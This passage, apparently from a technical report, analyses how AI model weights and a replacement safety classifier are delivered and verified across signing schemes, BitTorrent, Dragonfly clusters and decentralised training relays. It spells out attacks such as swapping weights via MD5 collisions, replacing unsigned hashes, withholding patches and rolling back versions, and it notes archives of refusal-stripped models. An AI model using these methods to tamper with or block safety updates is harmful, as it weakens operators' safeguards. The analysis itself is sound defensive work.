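NVIDIA has the clearest record of adoption. Since March 2025, it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, including its 131 GB edition of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the catalogue marks them with a badge. IBM signs its Granite models but describes the feature as experimental and warns that it may change in incompatible ways. Google worked with the model hub Kaggle on a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, under the uploader's own account. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), this would let users tell whether a model came from Meta or from an impostor's account.

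Hugging Face was not part of this first wave. In April 2025, Maruseac and colleagues wrote that nothing on hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle showed whether an uploaded model was the one its makers had intended to release. That same month, Red Hat described integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility. Publishers don't have to wait for hubs to support signing, because a detached signature can be stored as a separate file alongside the model.

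CoSAI divides adoption into three levels of maturity. At the first level, a signature ties a model's content to its creator. At the second, signatures also link the model to the models and data it was derived from. The third adds detailed claims about training and properties, which an organisation can check automatically against its own rules. The signatures from NVIDIA, IBM and the Kaggle prototype mostly belong to the first level, which is enough to detect changes made by a relay. The higher levels give the operator more information about where a model came from, but they do not help deliver a missing update.

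Google diagrams the points between training and use where an attacker could compromise a model, and argues that signing could prevent most of these attacks. CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That claim is essentially correct if the receiver checks every file against the right identity, and it applies to peer-to-peer relays as much as to hubs.

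A commenter on Hacker News objected that publishers could simply announce a model's hash. This works for a single release if the operator gets the hash from a trustworthy source. A public key is more useful for updates because the operator can have it long before the classifier turns out to be faulty, whereas nobody can know the replacement's hash until the publisher has made the replacement.

A stronger objection is that signatures achieve little because few receivers verify them, though the evidence for this is indirect. Sigstore's developers acknowledge that their signing tools leave users to enforce verification, and they built the Kubernetes add-on for that reason. NVIDIA and IBM ask users to install a separate tool and run the check by hand, which many people probably skip. The objection is plausible, but the companies' accounts don't report how many users check their models, so they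 can't show how large the problem is.

Supporters want to make checking automatic. In the Kaggle prototype, the hub verifies each signature and displays the result, and Sigstore expects some users to rely on the hub instead of checking for themselves. That is sensible for someone who downloads directly from a trusted hub, but an operator who receives the classifier from eight unknown peers cannot rely on the hub's result, because the hub has checked only its own copy.

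## Open-weight models shared by BitTorrent

An operator who receives files from unknown peers has to check them on their own machine. BitTorrent clients do this automatically during the download and reliably detect false data. Delivery depends on who is willing to share the files, and this varies a good deal among the sites that now distribute AI models by BitTorrent.

### From the info hash to the block

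A download begins with a torrent file or a magnet link, which is a short line of text containing little more than a hash. The core of a torrent file is the info dictionary, which lists the names and sizes of the files and the hashes needed to check them. The hash of this dictionary, called the info hash, identifies the whole download. A client that has only a magnet link gets the dictionary from its peers, hashes it and compares the result with the info hash. If the two match, the client can trust the hashes inside. The info dictionary therefore works as a manifest, with the info hash as its content address.

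No signature is involved, so the operator has to rely on the source of the info hash. The correct info hash lets the operator detect any altered data, but if the hash is wrong, the client will download the wrong files and every check will pass. An info hash also refers to one fixed set of files. The replacement classifier therefore has a different info hash from the faulty one, and an operator who knows only the old hash will receive an exact copy of the faulty classifier.

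In version 1 of the protocol, the info dictionary divides the data into pieces of equal size and lists a SHA-1 hash for each. Peers send the data in smaller blocks of 16 KiB, but the client can check only a complete piece. In version 2, the dictionary contains the root of a Merkle tree for each file, so the client can check each block. To do this, it requests the hashes between the block and the root from its peers. Cohen's specification forbids a peer from sending a block but refusing to send its hashes.

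Older clients cannot read version 2, so a publisher can create a hybrid torrent that describes the same files in both formats. The hybrid has two info hashes and two swarms. A client that joins both must check that the two descriptions agree and that every piece matches both kinds of hash. Without this check, someone could create a hybrid torrent that delivers different files to users of old and new clients.

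BitTorrent v1 still depends on SHA-1, for which Google has produced a collision. Norberg, a libtorrent developer, called the risk mostly theoretical in TorrentFreak's *Libtorrent Adds Support for BitTorrent v2, a Potential Game-Changer*, but added that this could change. A collision helps someone who creates a torrent and can prepare two pieces with the same hash in advance. A relay has a much harder task because it must match the hash of a piece someone else made.

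### One false block in 84.5 GB

A large model shows the practical difference between the versions. The biggest one in the catalogue of LibreAGI, a file-sharing site for AI models, is 84.5 GB, according to PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for users of the AI library PyTorch. With the 16 MiB pieces that LibreAGI recommends, the model has 5,037 pieces of 1,024 blocks each. Suppose one block is false and the receiver has a 100 Mbit/s connection.

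| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit the client can check | 16 MiB | 16 KiB |
| Data to download again | 16 MiB | 16 KiB |
| Extra download time | 1.3 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| Sender of the false block | unclear if several peers supplied the piece | known immediately |
| Hashes in the info dictionary | 101 KB | 32 bytes per file |

One false block is harmless in either version, but an attacker can send more. Under version 1, one false block in every piece adds up to only 82.5 MB, but it makes all 84.5 GB fail the check, and the receiver loses almost two hours. Under version 2, replacing the same blocks would take less than seven seconds, and the client would have dropped the attacker after the first. Scattered false blocks are nearly as damaging under version 1. If one block in 1,000 is false, chosen at random, about 64% of the pieces fail.

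Smaller pieces are one possible solution, but they add overhead. With 16 KiB pieces, the list of SHA-1 hashes for this model would grow from 101 KB to 103 MB. The message that peers send to show which pieces they have, which uses one bit per piece, would grow from 630 bytes to 645 KB. libtorrent's *smart-ban* (2011) lists other drawbacks, the most important being slower disk access. The post suggested a tree with 16 KiB blocks at the bottom regardless of piece size, and one tree per file, but called this "a pretty radical change to the protocol". Version 2 later adopted both ideas.

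For the operator's 500 MB classifier, version 1 is good enough if the publisher chooses a sensible piece size. With 256 KiB pieces, the hash list would be only 38 KB, and a false block would spoil 256 KiB. Smaller pieces also spread faster, because a peer can pass a piece on only after it has received and verified all of it, as *bep 0030*, an earlier proposal for hash trees in BitTorrent, points out.

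### Finding the peer that sent it

Under version 1, when a piece assembled from several peers fails verification, the client has to work out which of them cheated. The simplest rule is to drop any peer that has contributed to several failed pieces. This also punishes honest peers, because the rule treats a peer that supplied 1,023 good blocks of a failed piece the same as the attacker who supplied the one false block. An attacker can exploit this by supplying a little false data for many pieces, so that the victim's client gradually cuts off the honest peers.

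Leaked emails suggest that a change to the client uTorrent weakened attacks that used false data. In 2007, MediaDefender, a company that disrupted file sharing on behalf of copyright owners, was sending false blocks into swarms. An older version of uTorrent dropped any peer that had uploaded bad data five times or more. A newer version also counted the good pieces each peer had contributed, and dropped peers with a poor ratio of good to bad. A MediaDefender employee complained that "now the only peers getting banned are ours", and added that the attacks of a competitor, MediaSentry, no longer worked on the newest version either. The emails are fairly good evidence because they show an attacker privately admitting failure, but they cover only one client at one moment.

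uTorrent and libtorrent later used a more precise method called smart ban. When a piece fails, the client records a hash of each block and the peer that sent it. It then downloads the piece again. If a peer now sends a different version of a block it sent before, the client drops it at once, since the two cannot both be right. Once the piece passes, the client knows the correct blocks, compares them with its records and drops every peer whose block was different. An honest peer is safe under this rule. The weakness is that the client may have to obtain one correct copy of the piece before it can identify anyone, and an attacker who changes identity between attempts can make that take longer.

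Version 2 makes this investigation unnecessary. TorrentFreak's article presents the hash trees as a way to prevent pollution attacks, in which outsiders slow down a swarm with false data. That description is fair, but attackers can also slow down a swarm without sending false data.

### Peers that take up room

Dhungel and colleagues (2008) studied attacks by peers that send false blocks and by uncooperative peers, which join a swarm but do not help others download. A client can replace a useless peer if it knows others. The problem is harder when attackers compete for the few peers that have the file.

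A seeder is a peer that has the complete file and uploads it. In the algorithm Cohen describes, a peer uploads to four others at a time, one per upload slot. A seeder gives three of its slots to the peers that download fastest and rotates the fourth every 30 seconds so that others get a chance. An attacker with fast connections can therefore occupy three slots by downloading the genuine file. It can also register many Sybil identities to compete for the fourth.

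Suppose the operator's classifier has a single seeder with an upload speed of 100 Mbit/s, and 99 Sybil identities compete with the operator for the rotating slot. If each has the same chance, the operator gets a 30-second turn once every 50 minutes on average. At a quarter of the seeder's upload speed, it receives about 94 MB per turn, so it needs six turns, or about five hours, to download the 500 MB classifier. The 84.5 GB model would take about a month. These figures assume that the attacker always beats the operator to the other slots, and real clients may choose their peers differently. The specification also gives new connections three times the usual chance of getting the rotating slot, which favours an attacker that keeps reconnecting.

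Hash trees don't prevent this attack because it involves no false data. Having more seeders helps, because the attacker has to fill each one's slots separately. A publisher could also run a seeder that reserves slots for known operators.

### Three sites and one hub

Several sites that offer AI models by BitTorrent drew attention in 2026. Their common motive is a general concern about dependence on Hugging Face. If an author or the company removes a model there, only people who have already downloaded the files still have them. An automated news summary, 0dev's *Torrenting and P2P networks emerge as legal, decentralized alternatives for sharing AI*, connects the interest in llama.garden with a more specific concern that Nvidia might buy Hugging Face, and mentions fears that a new owner could censor models or change the terms of service.

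llama.garden publishes its listings through Nostr, a system in which independent servers pass on short signed messages. A visitor who finds that a model has no seeders can publish a signal to that effect, but the visitor's computer must first spend about ten seconds on a computational puzzle. The puzzle is supposed to make false signals expensive. It does so only to a degree, since one computer running all day could still produce 8,640 of them. According to 0dev's *Torrenting emerges as a legal, decentralized alternative for downloading AI models*, llama.garden creates version 1 torrents and uses Hugging Face as a web seed, an ordinary web server that supplies pieces alongside the peers. As long as Hugging Face keeps the model, a download can then succeed even with no seeders. Once it removes the model, only the peers are left.

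Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises magnet links that nobody can take down. The site mirrors Hugging Face models that have one of two permissive licences, and lists more than 669,000 as eligible. It shows Hugging Face's SHA-256 hash for every file, so users can confirm that a download is identical to the copy on Hugging Face. Permanence depends on seeders, and the site's listings showed few. The trending models on the front page had between one and nine each where the site gave a number. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 765 GB, had one. A single seeder at 100 Mbit/s needs 17 hours to upload that model once, and if it goes offline before another peer has everything, the swarm can no longer supply a complete copy.

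LibreAGI is a private tracker, so only members can use it. Alvy (2026), in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, welcomed it as an archive of models that might otherwise disappear, valuable to historians and people who work with AI. He also named two similar collections, LLM Torrents and DrForbin, and argued that the libraries as a whole will survive even if some sites fail.

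That is true of a given model only if more than one site has it, and the models Alvy names for the two other collections are different. Even when two sites hold the same model, their torrents don't automatically share peers, because any difference in the info dictionary gives a different info hash and therefore a separate swarm. LibreAGI's recommended command adds the site's own tag to the dictionary, which guarantees a different hash. In version 2 of BitTorrent, identical files always have the same Merkle root, as libtorrent explains, so a client could recognise the file in another swarm and fetch it from there.

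All three projects still depend on Hugging Face. Pirate Face accepts only models that are already on Hugging Face, although it plans to let people publish directly. LibreAGI requires every upload to match a public Hugging Face repository. A publisher whose replacement classifier is not on Hugging Face cannot currently offer it through either site.

### Park's check of LibreAGI

LibreAGI publishes a signed catalogue, which Park Junghwan examined for PyTorchKR on 1 December 2026. It had 33 entries totalling about 936 GB. Each entry gives the source repository on Hugging Face, the exact commit (a saved state of the repository), a hash of each file and the complete info dictionary. For all 33, the info hash was correct, and the file sizes and hashes matched those of the source commit. The catalogue's signature was also valid.

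This result shows that the catalogue describes the same files as Hugging Face, which is reassuring because the site's operators are anonymous and its first capture in the Internet Archive dates from 1 November. A member should still hash the finished download and compare the result with the SHA-256 hash in the catalogue, because the client checks only the torrent's separate piece hashes. If someone built a torrent from altered weights and copied the genuine SHA-256 hashes into its catalogue entry, the client would accept every piece, and only that comparison would reveal the change.

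Park also found a licensing error in the catalogue, which lists four compressed versions of a Qwen model under Apache 2.0, although their Hugging Face pages refer to the original model's licence. The signature could not prevent this error because it shows only that the key holder approved the entry.

He could not check whether anyone was seeding the models because he had no access to the members' area, and the public catalogue does not list the number of copies. His check therefore provides a lot of information about the files' integrity but does not show whether the network can deliver them.

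### Why the key has to be pinned

Park added a warning that the public key comes from the same website as the catalogue, so anyone who takes over the site can replace both. A visitor who then downloads both will find the signature valid.

The remedy is to pin the key, which means saving it now and accepting later catalogues only if they verify with the saved copy. Suppose the operator saves LibreAGI's key in December and an intruder takes over the site in March. The intruder's catalogue fails the check because the intruder does not have the old private key. Someone who visits for the first time in March has no saved key and accepts the false catalogue.

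Pinning matters most if the LibreAGI site disappears, which is the situation LibreAGI designed the catalogue for. The site's operators say that anyone could then rebuild the swarms. This is technically plausible because the info hash does not depend on the tracker's address, so a new tracker can use the same info dictionaries and members can continue to share the files they have. But the catalogue would come from strangers who had kept a copy, and with no official site from which to fetch the key, the pinned key would be the only way to tell a genuine copy from an altered one.

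Pinning works only if the key was genuine when the operator saved it. The operator can be more confident of this after comparing the key with copies that other people saved earlier. Pinning does not protect against LibreAGI's own staff or a thief who has the private key. A legitimate key change also looks like an attack unless the old key signs the new one. An old catalogue will still pass the check, but it includes its creation time, so a user can see how old it is.

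A publisher of safety classifiers can avoid most of this by including its public key in the first release, much as The Update Framework requires client programs to ship with trusted keys.

### Paying members to keep copies

LibreAGI tries to ensure delivery by rewarding members for seeding. Credits increase with the size of the model and the time spent seeding it, and a member who seeds the only remaining copy earns four times the basic rate. The higher rate encourages seeding where it helps most, since a second copy of a model reduces the risk of loss far more than a tenth. If each holder has a 30% chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others, a model with one copy has a 30% chance of disappearing from the swarm in that time. With three copies the chance is 2.7%, and with seven it is about 0.02%.

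These figures hold only if the copies have separate holders, and one of LibreAGI's rules takes this into account. A member may seed a model from up to three clients, but the site counts them as one copy. The rule works only if each person has just one account. New members have to apply or be invited, so the staff act as the authority that Douceur considered necessary against Sybil identities. But the staff have little information for judging applicants. Applicants give a name to go by, a reason for joining and the models they will seed, and may add a link to their work. They are not asked for an email address.

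Another difficulty is that seeders report their own seeding to the tracker. Wicht, Tong and colleagues (2025) criticise private trackers in *Persistent BitTorrent Trackers* for relying on self-reported upload statistics that nobody can verify. They propose replacing the reports with cryptographic attestations and storing members' reputations in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, so that the reputations would survive if a tracker shut down. LibreAGI rewards seeding time instead of uploads, but a client can also misreport how much of a file it has. If the site relies on these reports alone, a member could collect credits for an 84.5 GB model without storing any of it.

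The site could test members by requesting random parts of the files they claim to have. A member who stores only 90% of a model would pass 44 such requests less than 1% of the time. The test would transfer 738 MB under version 1, where each request has to cover a whole piece, but less than 1 MB under version 2, where single blocks are enough. A dishonest member could still pass by fetching the requested parts from Hugging Face and relaying them. That member could no longer supply the files if they disappeared from Hugging Face, which is when the archive would need them.

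The quadruple rate also gives a sole holder a reason to upload slowly or not at all, because the rate ends once another member has completed a copy. Credits for time do not correct this, because a seeder that sends nothing earns as much as one that sends a lot. The strength of this incentive depends on what members can do with their credits. The site could remove it by giving the first holder bonus credits for each new copy that another member completes.

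### A closed door and a single list

LibreAGI's torrents contain a private flag, which instructs clients to turn off the DHT and peer exchange, in which peers share the addresses of other peers. The tracker is then the only source of addresses. This helps delivery because attacks on DHT lookups have no effect, and an attacker must become a member to fill the swarm with Sybil identities.

But the tracker is now a relay that every member must go through. When it is offline, newcomers cannot find the seeders. It can also treat members differently, because each torrent file contains a personal key that identifies the member to the tracker. If the tracker gave the operator an empty list of seeders and everyone else a full one, the operator could not tell whether the model really had no seeders. The operator has only one disjoint path, however many members hold the file. Wicht and colleagues likewise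 describe the central servers of private trackers as single points of failure.

If the site closed, a successor that kept the old info hashes would also keep the flag, which is part of the info dictionary, and its users would again depend on a tracker. Removing the flag would open the swarm to everyone but would change the info hash, so members would have to load new torrent files. They could reuse the data already on their disks.

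This kind of secrecy has no benefit for a safety classifier, because the publisher wants every operator to have the file, including those who would never apply to join an archive. A public torrent with the DHT enabled, two or three unrelated trackers and a web seed run by the publisher would give operators several independent ways to find it.

### What members choose to preserve

Of the 33 models in LibreAGI's catalogue, 23 (70%) are "abliterated", meaning modified so that they no longer refuse requests. These 23 make up about 42% of the catalogue's data. Thirty of the 33 models belong to the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

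The selection makes sense for an archive meant to save the models most likely to disappear, since a hub under pressure might well remove modified models like these first. However, Park found that all 30 source repositories were still on Hugging Face and open to everyone.

Members decide what to upload, the staff approve it, and whoever stores it earns credits. This arrangement gives no priority to files that other people's safety depends on. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests may interest few people who collect models without refusals, and the site would accept it only under one of three licences. If a member did upload it, the quadruple rate would apply, as it does for any other rare file, so the system could preserve safety-related files if members cared about them or if someone paid for the storage.

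Permanence can also be a problem for the publisher, who cannot withdraw a faulty classifier once it is in a swarm. Seeders who never hear about the fault will go on serving the file, and it will still pass every hash check. The replacement starts with the publisher as its only seeder, while the old version may have dozens. An operator who picks the torrent with the most seeders, normally a sensible choice because it downloads fastest, would then get the faulty version.

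## Weights sent through clusters and decentralised training networks

In a BitTorrent swarm, each client finds its own peers. Organisations that move weights between many machines every day usually decide in advance which machines may pass files on. Dragonfly, INTELLECT-2 and PULSESync do this with different assumptions about trust. A Dragonfly cluster relies on nearly all of its machines being honest. INTELLECT-2 relied on its relays but not on the computers that received the weights. With PULSESync, a receiver needs to trust only the trainer's signing key to detect false weights, but it still needs honest relays to get the true ones.

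### Dragonfly: one download for the whole cluster

Dragonfly distributes files within a cluster, a group of machines that a company runs together. One machine, the seed peer, downloads the model from the hub in pieces. A scheduler directs the other machines to a source for each piece. According to CNCF, the seed peer can share a piece as soon as it arrives, so the other machines start receiving the model before the seed peer has all of it. In CNCF's example, 200 machines can share a single 130 GB download from the hub this way.

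The scheduler protects the hub from overload and finds peers for each machine. However, a faulty or malicious scheduler could eclipse a machine by sending it only to peers that don't have the file.

Dragonfly can protect connections with mutual TLS, an encryption protocol in which both ends prove their identity with certificates, which are issued by a central server called the manager. If this works, an outsider on the network cannot pose as a machine in the cluster or change data in transit. Dragonfly also uses a hash of each piece to detect damaged data, so a machine that receives a bad piece only has to download that piece again, as in BitTorrent.

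### What the auditors found

*DragonFly2 Security Assessment* (Płatek and Alws, 2023) describes serious weaknesses in both the certificates and the piece checks. Płatek and Alws, consultants from the security company Trail of Bits, examined the code for two weeks in July 2023 and reported 19 problems, five of high severity.

The manager issued a certificate for any network address a machine asked for, without checking that the machine had that address. An attacker inside the cluster could get a certificate for the seed peer's address and, if it could also redirect the seed peer's traffic, impersonate that peer. Płatek and Alws concluded that this made the identity check useless.

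The piece checks used one MD5 hash per piece, and a SHA-256 hash covered the list of MD5 hashes. SHA-256 is sound, but attackers can create two pieces with the same MD5 hash and swap one for the other without changing the list or its SHA-256 hash.

In the auditors' example, an attacker prepares two versions of a program, one harmless and one malicious, whose pieces have matching MD5 hashes. Other users test the harmless version and vouch for it. The victim then receives the malicious version, and its hash matches the one they expected. The same attack would probably work well with model weights, because the attacker has to hide some random-looking bytes in each piece and nobody reads weights by eye.

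As with SHA-1 in BitTorrent, collisions do not help a relay alter an honest publisher's classifier, so the weakness matters most to companies that take models from uploaders they don't know.

More seriously for the operator, any peer could also read and write files anywhere on another peer's machine, and the auditors showed how an attacker could replace the Dragonfly program with a backdoored version. Checking the classifier's signature is little protection if a peer can then replace the program that does the checking. The developers' first fix stopped peers from overwriting existing files this way, but peers could still add new ones, such as an extra pickle file in the classifier's folder. The OpenSSF tool would reject that file by default, but only if the operator ran the tool after the file appeared.

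### Advisories that give an early date for the fix

Public advisories about these problems appeared on 17 September 2025, more than two years after the audit. OSV's *GHSA-hx2h-vjw2-8r54* (2025) covers the MD5 hashes, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-59353* (2025) covers the certificates. Both list 2.1.0 as the fixed version.

The dates make it doubtful that version 2.1.0 fixed both problems. Dragonfly (2023) announced that version on 7 August 2023, but eleven days later Płatek and Alws reviewed the developers' fixes and listed both problems as unresolved. In the certificate code, the developers had removed the lines marked as unfinished without adding the missing check. The release may have contained changes the reviewers never saw, but more likely the advisories name too early a version. Companies still running 2.1.0 may therefore be vulnerable.

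The reviewers did confirm fixes for the problems in two other advisories. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59410* (2025), the scheduler fetched very small files over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could change them in transit. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59347* (2025), the manager did not verify the server's certificate when it downloaded files to load into the cluster before anyone requested them, so an attacker could supply false data that the cluster would then distribute. If the cluster computes its piece hashes from the false data, every later check passes, because the checks confirm only that a machine received what the first machine downloaded.

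The audit no longer describes all of today's software, because the developers have since rewritten the client in the programming language Rust, as CNCF's *Dragonfly v2.2.0 is released!* (2025) reports. But pkg.go.dev's *digest* (2026), which documents part of version 2.4.1, still lists MD5 as a supported hash function, along with SHA-256, the newer BLAKE3 and CRC32. CRC32 is a checksum for catching accidental errors, and an attacker can easily match it. The list does not show which function checks the pieces.

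After the transfer, each machine can check a signed model's finished files against the publisher's signed manifest. This detects swapped pieces, false data loaded by the manager and any other change made inside the cluster before the check, whatever hash function Dragonfly uses. It is a simpler workaround for the weak hashes than upgrading, which OSV lists as the only effective one.

CNCF TAG-Security's *Dragonfly TAG-Security Security Assessment* (2025) recommends adding signatures within the system. The reviewers noted that only TLS protected the hashes that identify the content a machine should fetch. If a machine ends up with a wrong hash, nobody can tell where the mistake occurred without signed metadata from the manager. They also called the system brittle because a compromise of one component could easily spread to others. A manager's signature would help trace errors, but only the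 publisher's signature covers the whole route, since a file could already be false when it reaches the cluster.

Neither kind of signature guarantees delivery. The reviewers warned that slow transfers could cause a client to crash or hang, and the developers changed the client in response. The client that Płatek and Alws examined could also bypass its peers and download directly from the original source, unless a request disabled this.

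CNCF describes clusters without internet access, where someone loads the model onto the seed peer in advance. If that person never hears that a faulty classifier has been replaced, every machine in the cluster keeps the faulty version. CNCF also recommends that automated tests request a fixed version of a model so that the results are repeatable. This is good practice for tests, but a production system with the same setting would keep installing the faulty classifier after its replacement came out, even with no attacker involved.

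### INTELLECT-2: one hash for 62 GB

In INTELLECT-2, from May 2025, outside contributors' computers, called workers, used the current model to attempt mathematics and programming problems. They sent their answers to the training servers, which used them to compute the next version of the model. Each version was 62 GB and took 14 minutes on average to reach the workers, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026). That is a rate of about 590 Mbit/s.

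SHARDCAST, the system that distributed the weights, split each version into shards, which relays began passing on before they had the complete version. Each worker chose a relay at random, with probability proportional to the relay's bandwidth multiplied by its success rate, so that workers would not all crowd onto the fastest one. The worker kept updating its estimates of both and occasionally tried relays it had neglected, in case they had improved.

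The worker could check only the assembled version, with a single SHA-256 hash. Suppose there are five equally fast relays and 62 shards of 1 GB each (both counts are invented), and one relay corrupts everything it sends. A worker that picks a relay at random for each shard gets about 12 bad shards, and its chance of getting none is 0.8^62, about one in a million. A single bad relay could therefore stop practically every worker from using any version, and each failed attempt would waste 14 minutes and 62 GB of downloads.

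If the whole file has only one hash, a failed check would not show which relay sent false data. The success rate might not show it either, if a transfer counts as successful once the data has arrived. Users would then soon stop choosing a relay that sent nothing, but could keep choosing one that quickly sent false shards. Sending false data is therefore a more effective attack than sending nothing.

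A signed list of the 62 shard hashes, about 2 KB per version, would have removed this advantage. The worker could have identified a bad shard after about 14 seconds, stopped using the relay and fetched the shard elsewhere.

Jaghouar and colleagues recognised that checks on individual shards would also have let workers exchange shards directly without trusting one another. They rejected direct exchange because it would have made the system more complex and exposed the workers' network addresses, so the team would have had to harden the volunteers' computers against attack.

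These are good reasons not to connect volunteers to each other, but they are not reasons to avoid hashing the shards. Workers could also have used shard hashes with the existing relays, and would then have depended less on every relay working correctly.

### A reference hash that travels with the weights

The training servers computed the reference hash and sent it to the relays along with other information about the version. The paper mentions no signature on this hash, although it describes signed invitations to new workers. The software may have signed the hash, but the check as described relies on the relays to deliver the right one.

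If the hash is unsigned, a relay that supplies both the weights and the hash can replace both, and the worker's check will pass. Getting the shards from several relays makes this harder. In the example with five relays, the dishonest one does not know which shards a worker will request from it, but it can alter a single shard and announce the hash of the version with only that shard changed.

The attack succeeds if the worker gets both the hash and the altered shard from the dishonest relay. The probability of this is 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%. The probability that the worker gets only one of them from that relay is 32%, and in that case the hashes don't match and the worker discards the version. The relay could improve its odds by being fast, since workers favour fast relays.

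INTELLECT-2 also checked whether workers had used false weights. Workers returned a compact record of the model's internal values with each answer, and a trusted validator recomputed these values to confirm that they came from the right model. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the method reliably detects altered models. It would have protected the training run from a relay that sent false weights, but an honest worker who received them could have been penalised. The operator of a safety classifier has no comparable protection, because nobody recomputes the classifier's decisions.

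Workers also had some protection against a freeze. They regularly checked a project-hosted counter that showed which version still needed answers. As long as the counter did not depend on the relays, a relay could not hide the existence of a new version. It could still have relabelled old weights as new if the accompanying information was unsigned. A publisher of safety classifiers could run a similar counter cheaply, since it would only have to send each operator the latest version number.

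### PULSESync: sending only what changed

Successive versions of a model in this kind of training are so similar that sending all the weights each time mostly repeats data the workers already have. Workers store weights in BF16, a low-precision 16-bit number format in which a weight generally changes only if an update is larger than about 1/256 of its value. For a weight of 0.1, that threshold is about 0.0004, roughly 130 times the typical update of around 0.000003. The trainer keeps more precise copies in which small updates add up, but Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights in the workers' versions stay the same from one step to the next.

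PULSESync saves bandwidth by sending patches that contain only the changed weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, a patch is about 108 MB, while a complete copy, called an anchor, is 14 GB. The trainer publishes a patch after every training step and an anchor every 50 steps. Each patch lists the positions of the changed weights and their new values, which the worker writes over the old ones. Because the worker does no arithmetic on the weights, rounding errors cannot build up, and its copy is identical to the trainer's bit for bit.

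The files come with a manifest of SHA-256 hashes signed with the trainer's key, so a relay can't replace both the weights and their hash, as one might have done in INTELLECT-2. Each patch also has a hash of the complete weights that the worker should have after applying it.

### What one missing patch costs

The disadvantage of patches is that each one depends on all those before it. Suppose a worker has version 100, which has an anchor, and the relays withhold patch 101. Patch 102 contains only the changes between versions 101 and 102, so applying it to version 100 would leave tens of millions of weights out of date, and the result would have the wrong hash. Later patches would fail for the same reason.

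The worker must wait for the anchor of version 150. It loses 49 versions, although the relays withheld only 108 MB of the 5.3 GB of patches published in that time. If a new version appears every 50 seconds, the interval that Miahi and Belilovsky use in their bandwidth estimates, the wait lasts about 41 minutes, not counting the time to publish and download the anchor. The loss is smaller if the relays withhold a later patch. Without patch 149, the worker loses only version 149, and the average loss over all positions is 24.5 versions.

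In the paper's recovery path, a worker that has fallen behind or just joined downloads the latest anchor and then applies every patch published since. On a 400 Mbit/s connection, a normal update takes 3.9 seconds, while recovery with an anchor and nine patches takes 315 seconds. With 49 patches, recovery would take almost eight minutes, or somewhat less if the worker downloads one patch while applying another.

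Recovery does not help while patch 101 is unavailable, because the route from the anchor of version 100 also requires it. The next anchor eventually repairs accidental failures, but relays that withhold a patch can also withhold the anchor. Miahi and Belilovsky describe the system as self-healing and able to tolerate any break in the network, which is true only of accidental failures. In their tests of PULSESync over the public internet, with three runs on each of two tasks, every transfer passed its check. They report no tests with hostile relays.

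Corrupt patches can also delay workers. When a hash does not match, the worker discards its weights and starts again from an anchor, so one wrong byte in a 108 MB patch can cause a 14 GB download, which takes nearly five minutes instead of a few seconds. It would be better to request the same patch from another relay first. The worker can do this because the signed manifest lets it check the patch file against its hash before applying it.

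More frequent anchors would limit the damage from a missing patch, but they take up much of the trainer's upload bandwidth. Publishing an additional patch every eight steps that covers all eight at once would use less bandwidth. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of the weights are still unchanged after eight steps. If a patch's size is proportional to the number of changed weights, the larger patch would be at most about 216 MB, or 27 MB per step, which adds about 25% to the patch data. A worker missing a small patch would then lose at most seven versions instead of 49. The worker would have to keep a copy of the weights from the start of each group of eight steps, which takes another 14 GB of storage.

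### When the newest patch is the missing one

A worker that has version 100 and finds patch 102 can easily detect that patch 101 is missing. But if the relays hide every patch after version 100, the worker has no gap to detect.

Workers learn about new versions from small ready markers, which the trainer uploads once the files are in place. If the latest marker a worker can see is for the version it already has, the published algorithm returns those weights, so a freeze produces no error.

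The algorithm also does not check whether the announced version is newer than the worker's own. If a relay announces version 60 as the latest to a worker that has version 100, the worker would treat this as a case for recovery, download the anchor of version 50 and apply ten patches. All the hashes would match, but the worker would end up with older weights. Remembering the highest version number would prevent this rollback, and the actual software may well do so. Detecting a freeze, in which a relay withholds newer versions, requires outside information, such as the version counter that INTELLECT-2 hosted for its workers.

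Patches are less attractive for the operator's classifier. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which a complete run of this kind of training changed 5–30% of a model's weights. If the publisher trained the replacement another way, nearly all of the weights might have changed. A patch would also save little time on a 500 MB file, and the operator would need exactly the right earlier version to use it. For a 130 GB model the saving could be worthwhile, especially if the publisher computed each patch from the last full release. The patches would be larger, but none would depend on another patch.

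### A few trusted relays or many unknown peers

The INTELLECT-2 project chose the relays itself, so an attacker could not surround a worker with thousands of fake ones. The relays' firewalls accepted traffic only from workers on the project's list of active participants, and the project could quickly block any that misbehaved. This protected the relays from flooding, but an error in the list, or an intruder who could edit it, could cut off any worker.

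As a rough illustration of the trade-off, suppose a trusted organisation has a 5% chance of failing to deliver the new classifier because of an outage, an intruder or government pressure. This invented figure can be compared with the risk of relying on eight peers chosen at random from an open network, some of whose members are malicious. The table shows the probability that an operator gets no honest source.

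| Sources the operator can use | Half of the open network is malicious | 90% of the open network is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Eight unknown peers | 0.4% | 43% |
| Relays run by one trusted organisation | 5% | 5% |
| Both of the above | 0.02% | 2% |
| Relays run by three unrelated trusted organisations | 0.01% | 0.01% |

One trusted organisation is better than eight unknown peers if more than about 69% of the open network is malicious. Adding servers under the same management hardly changes the organisation's 5% chance of failure, because anyone who can pressure the organisation can stop all its servers. Using three organisations is much more reliable, but only if they are unrelated.

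The two approaches also differ in how failures are distributed, which the percentages do not show. If half of the open network is malicious, about 39 out of 10,000 operators will be connected only to malicious peers, and the rest will get the corrected classifier. With one trusted organisation, everyone usually gets it, but there is a 5% chance that all 10,000 operators keep the faulty version at the same time. This second pattern is probably more dangerous for a safety classifier, because an attacker who knows how to get past the faulty version could use the same method against all of them.

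Because the file is signed, an operator can accept it from either kind of source. The operator could try the eight peers first and turn to the trusted relays if the file has not arrived within an hour. If half of the open network were malicious, the trusted relays would have to serve about 39 of the 10,000 operators and send roughly 20 GB, compared with 5 TB if everyone downloaded from them. They would still need capacity for much more, because about 4,300 operators would turn to them if 90% of the network were malicious.

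## GossipSub: a gossip protocol tested against malicious relays

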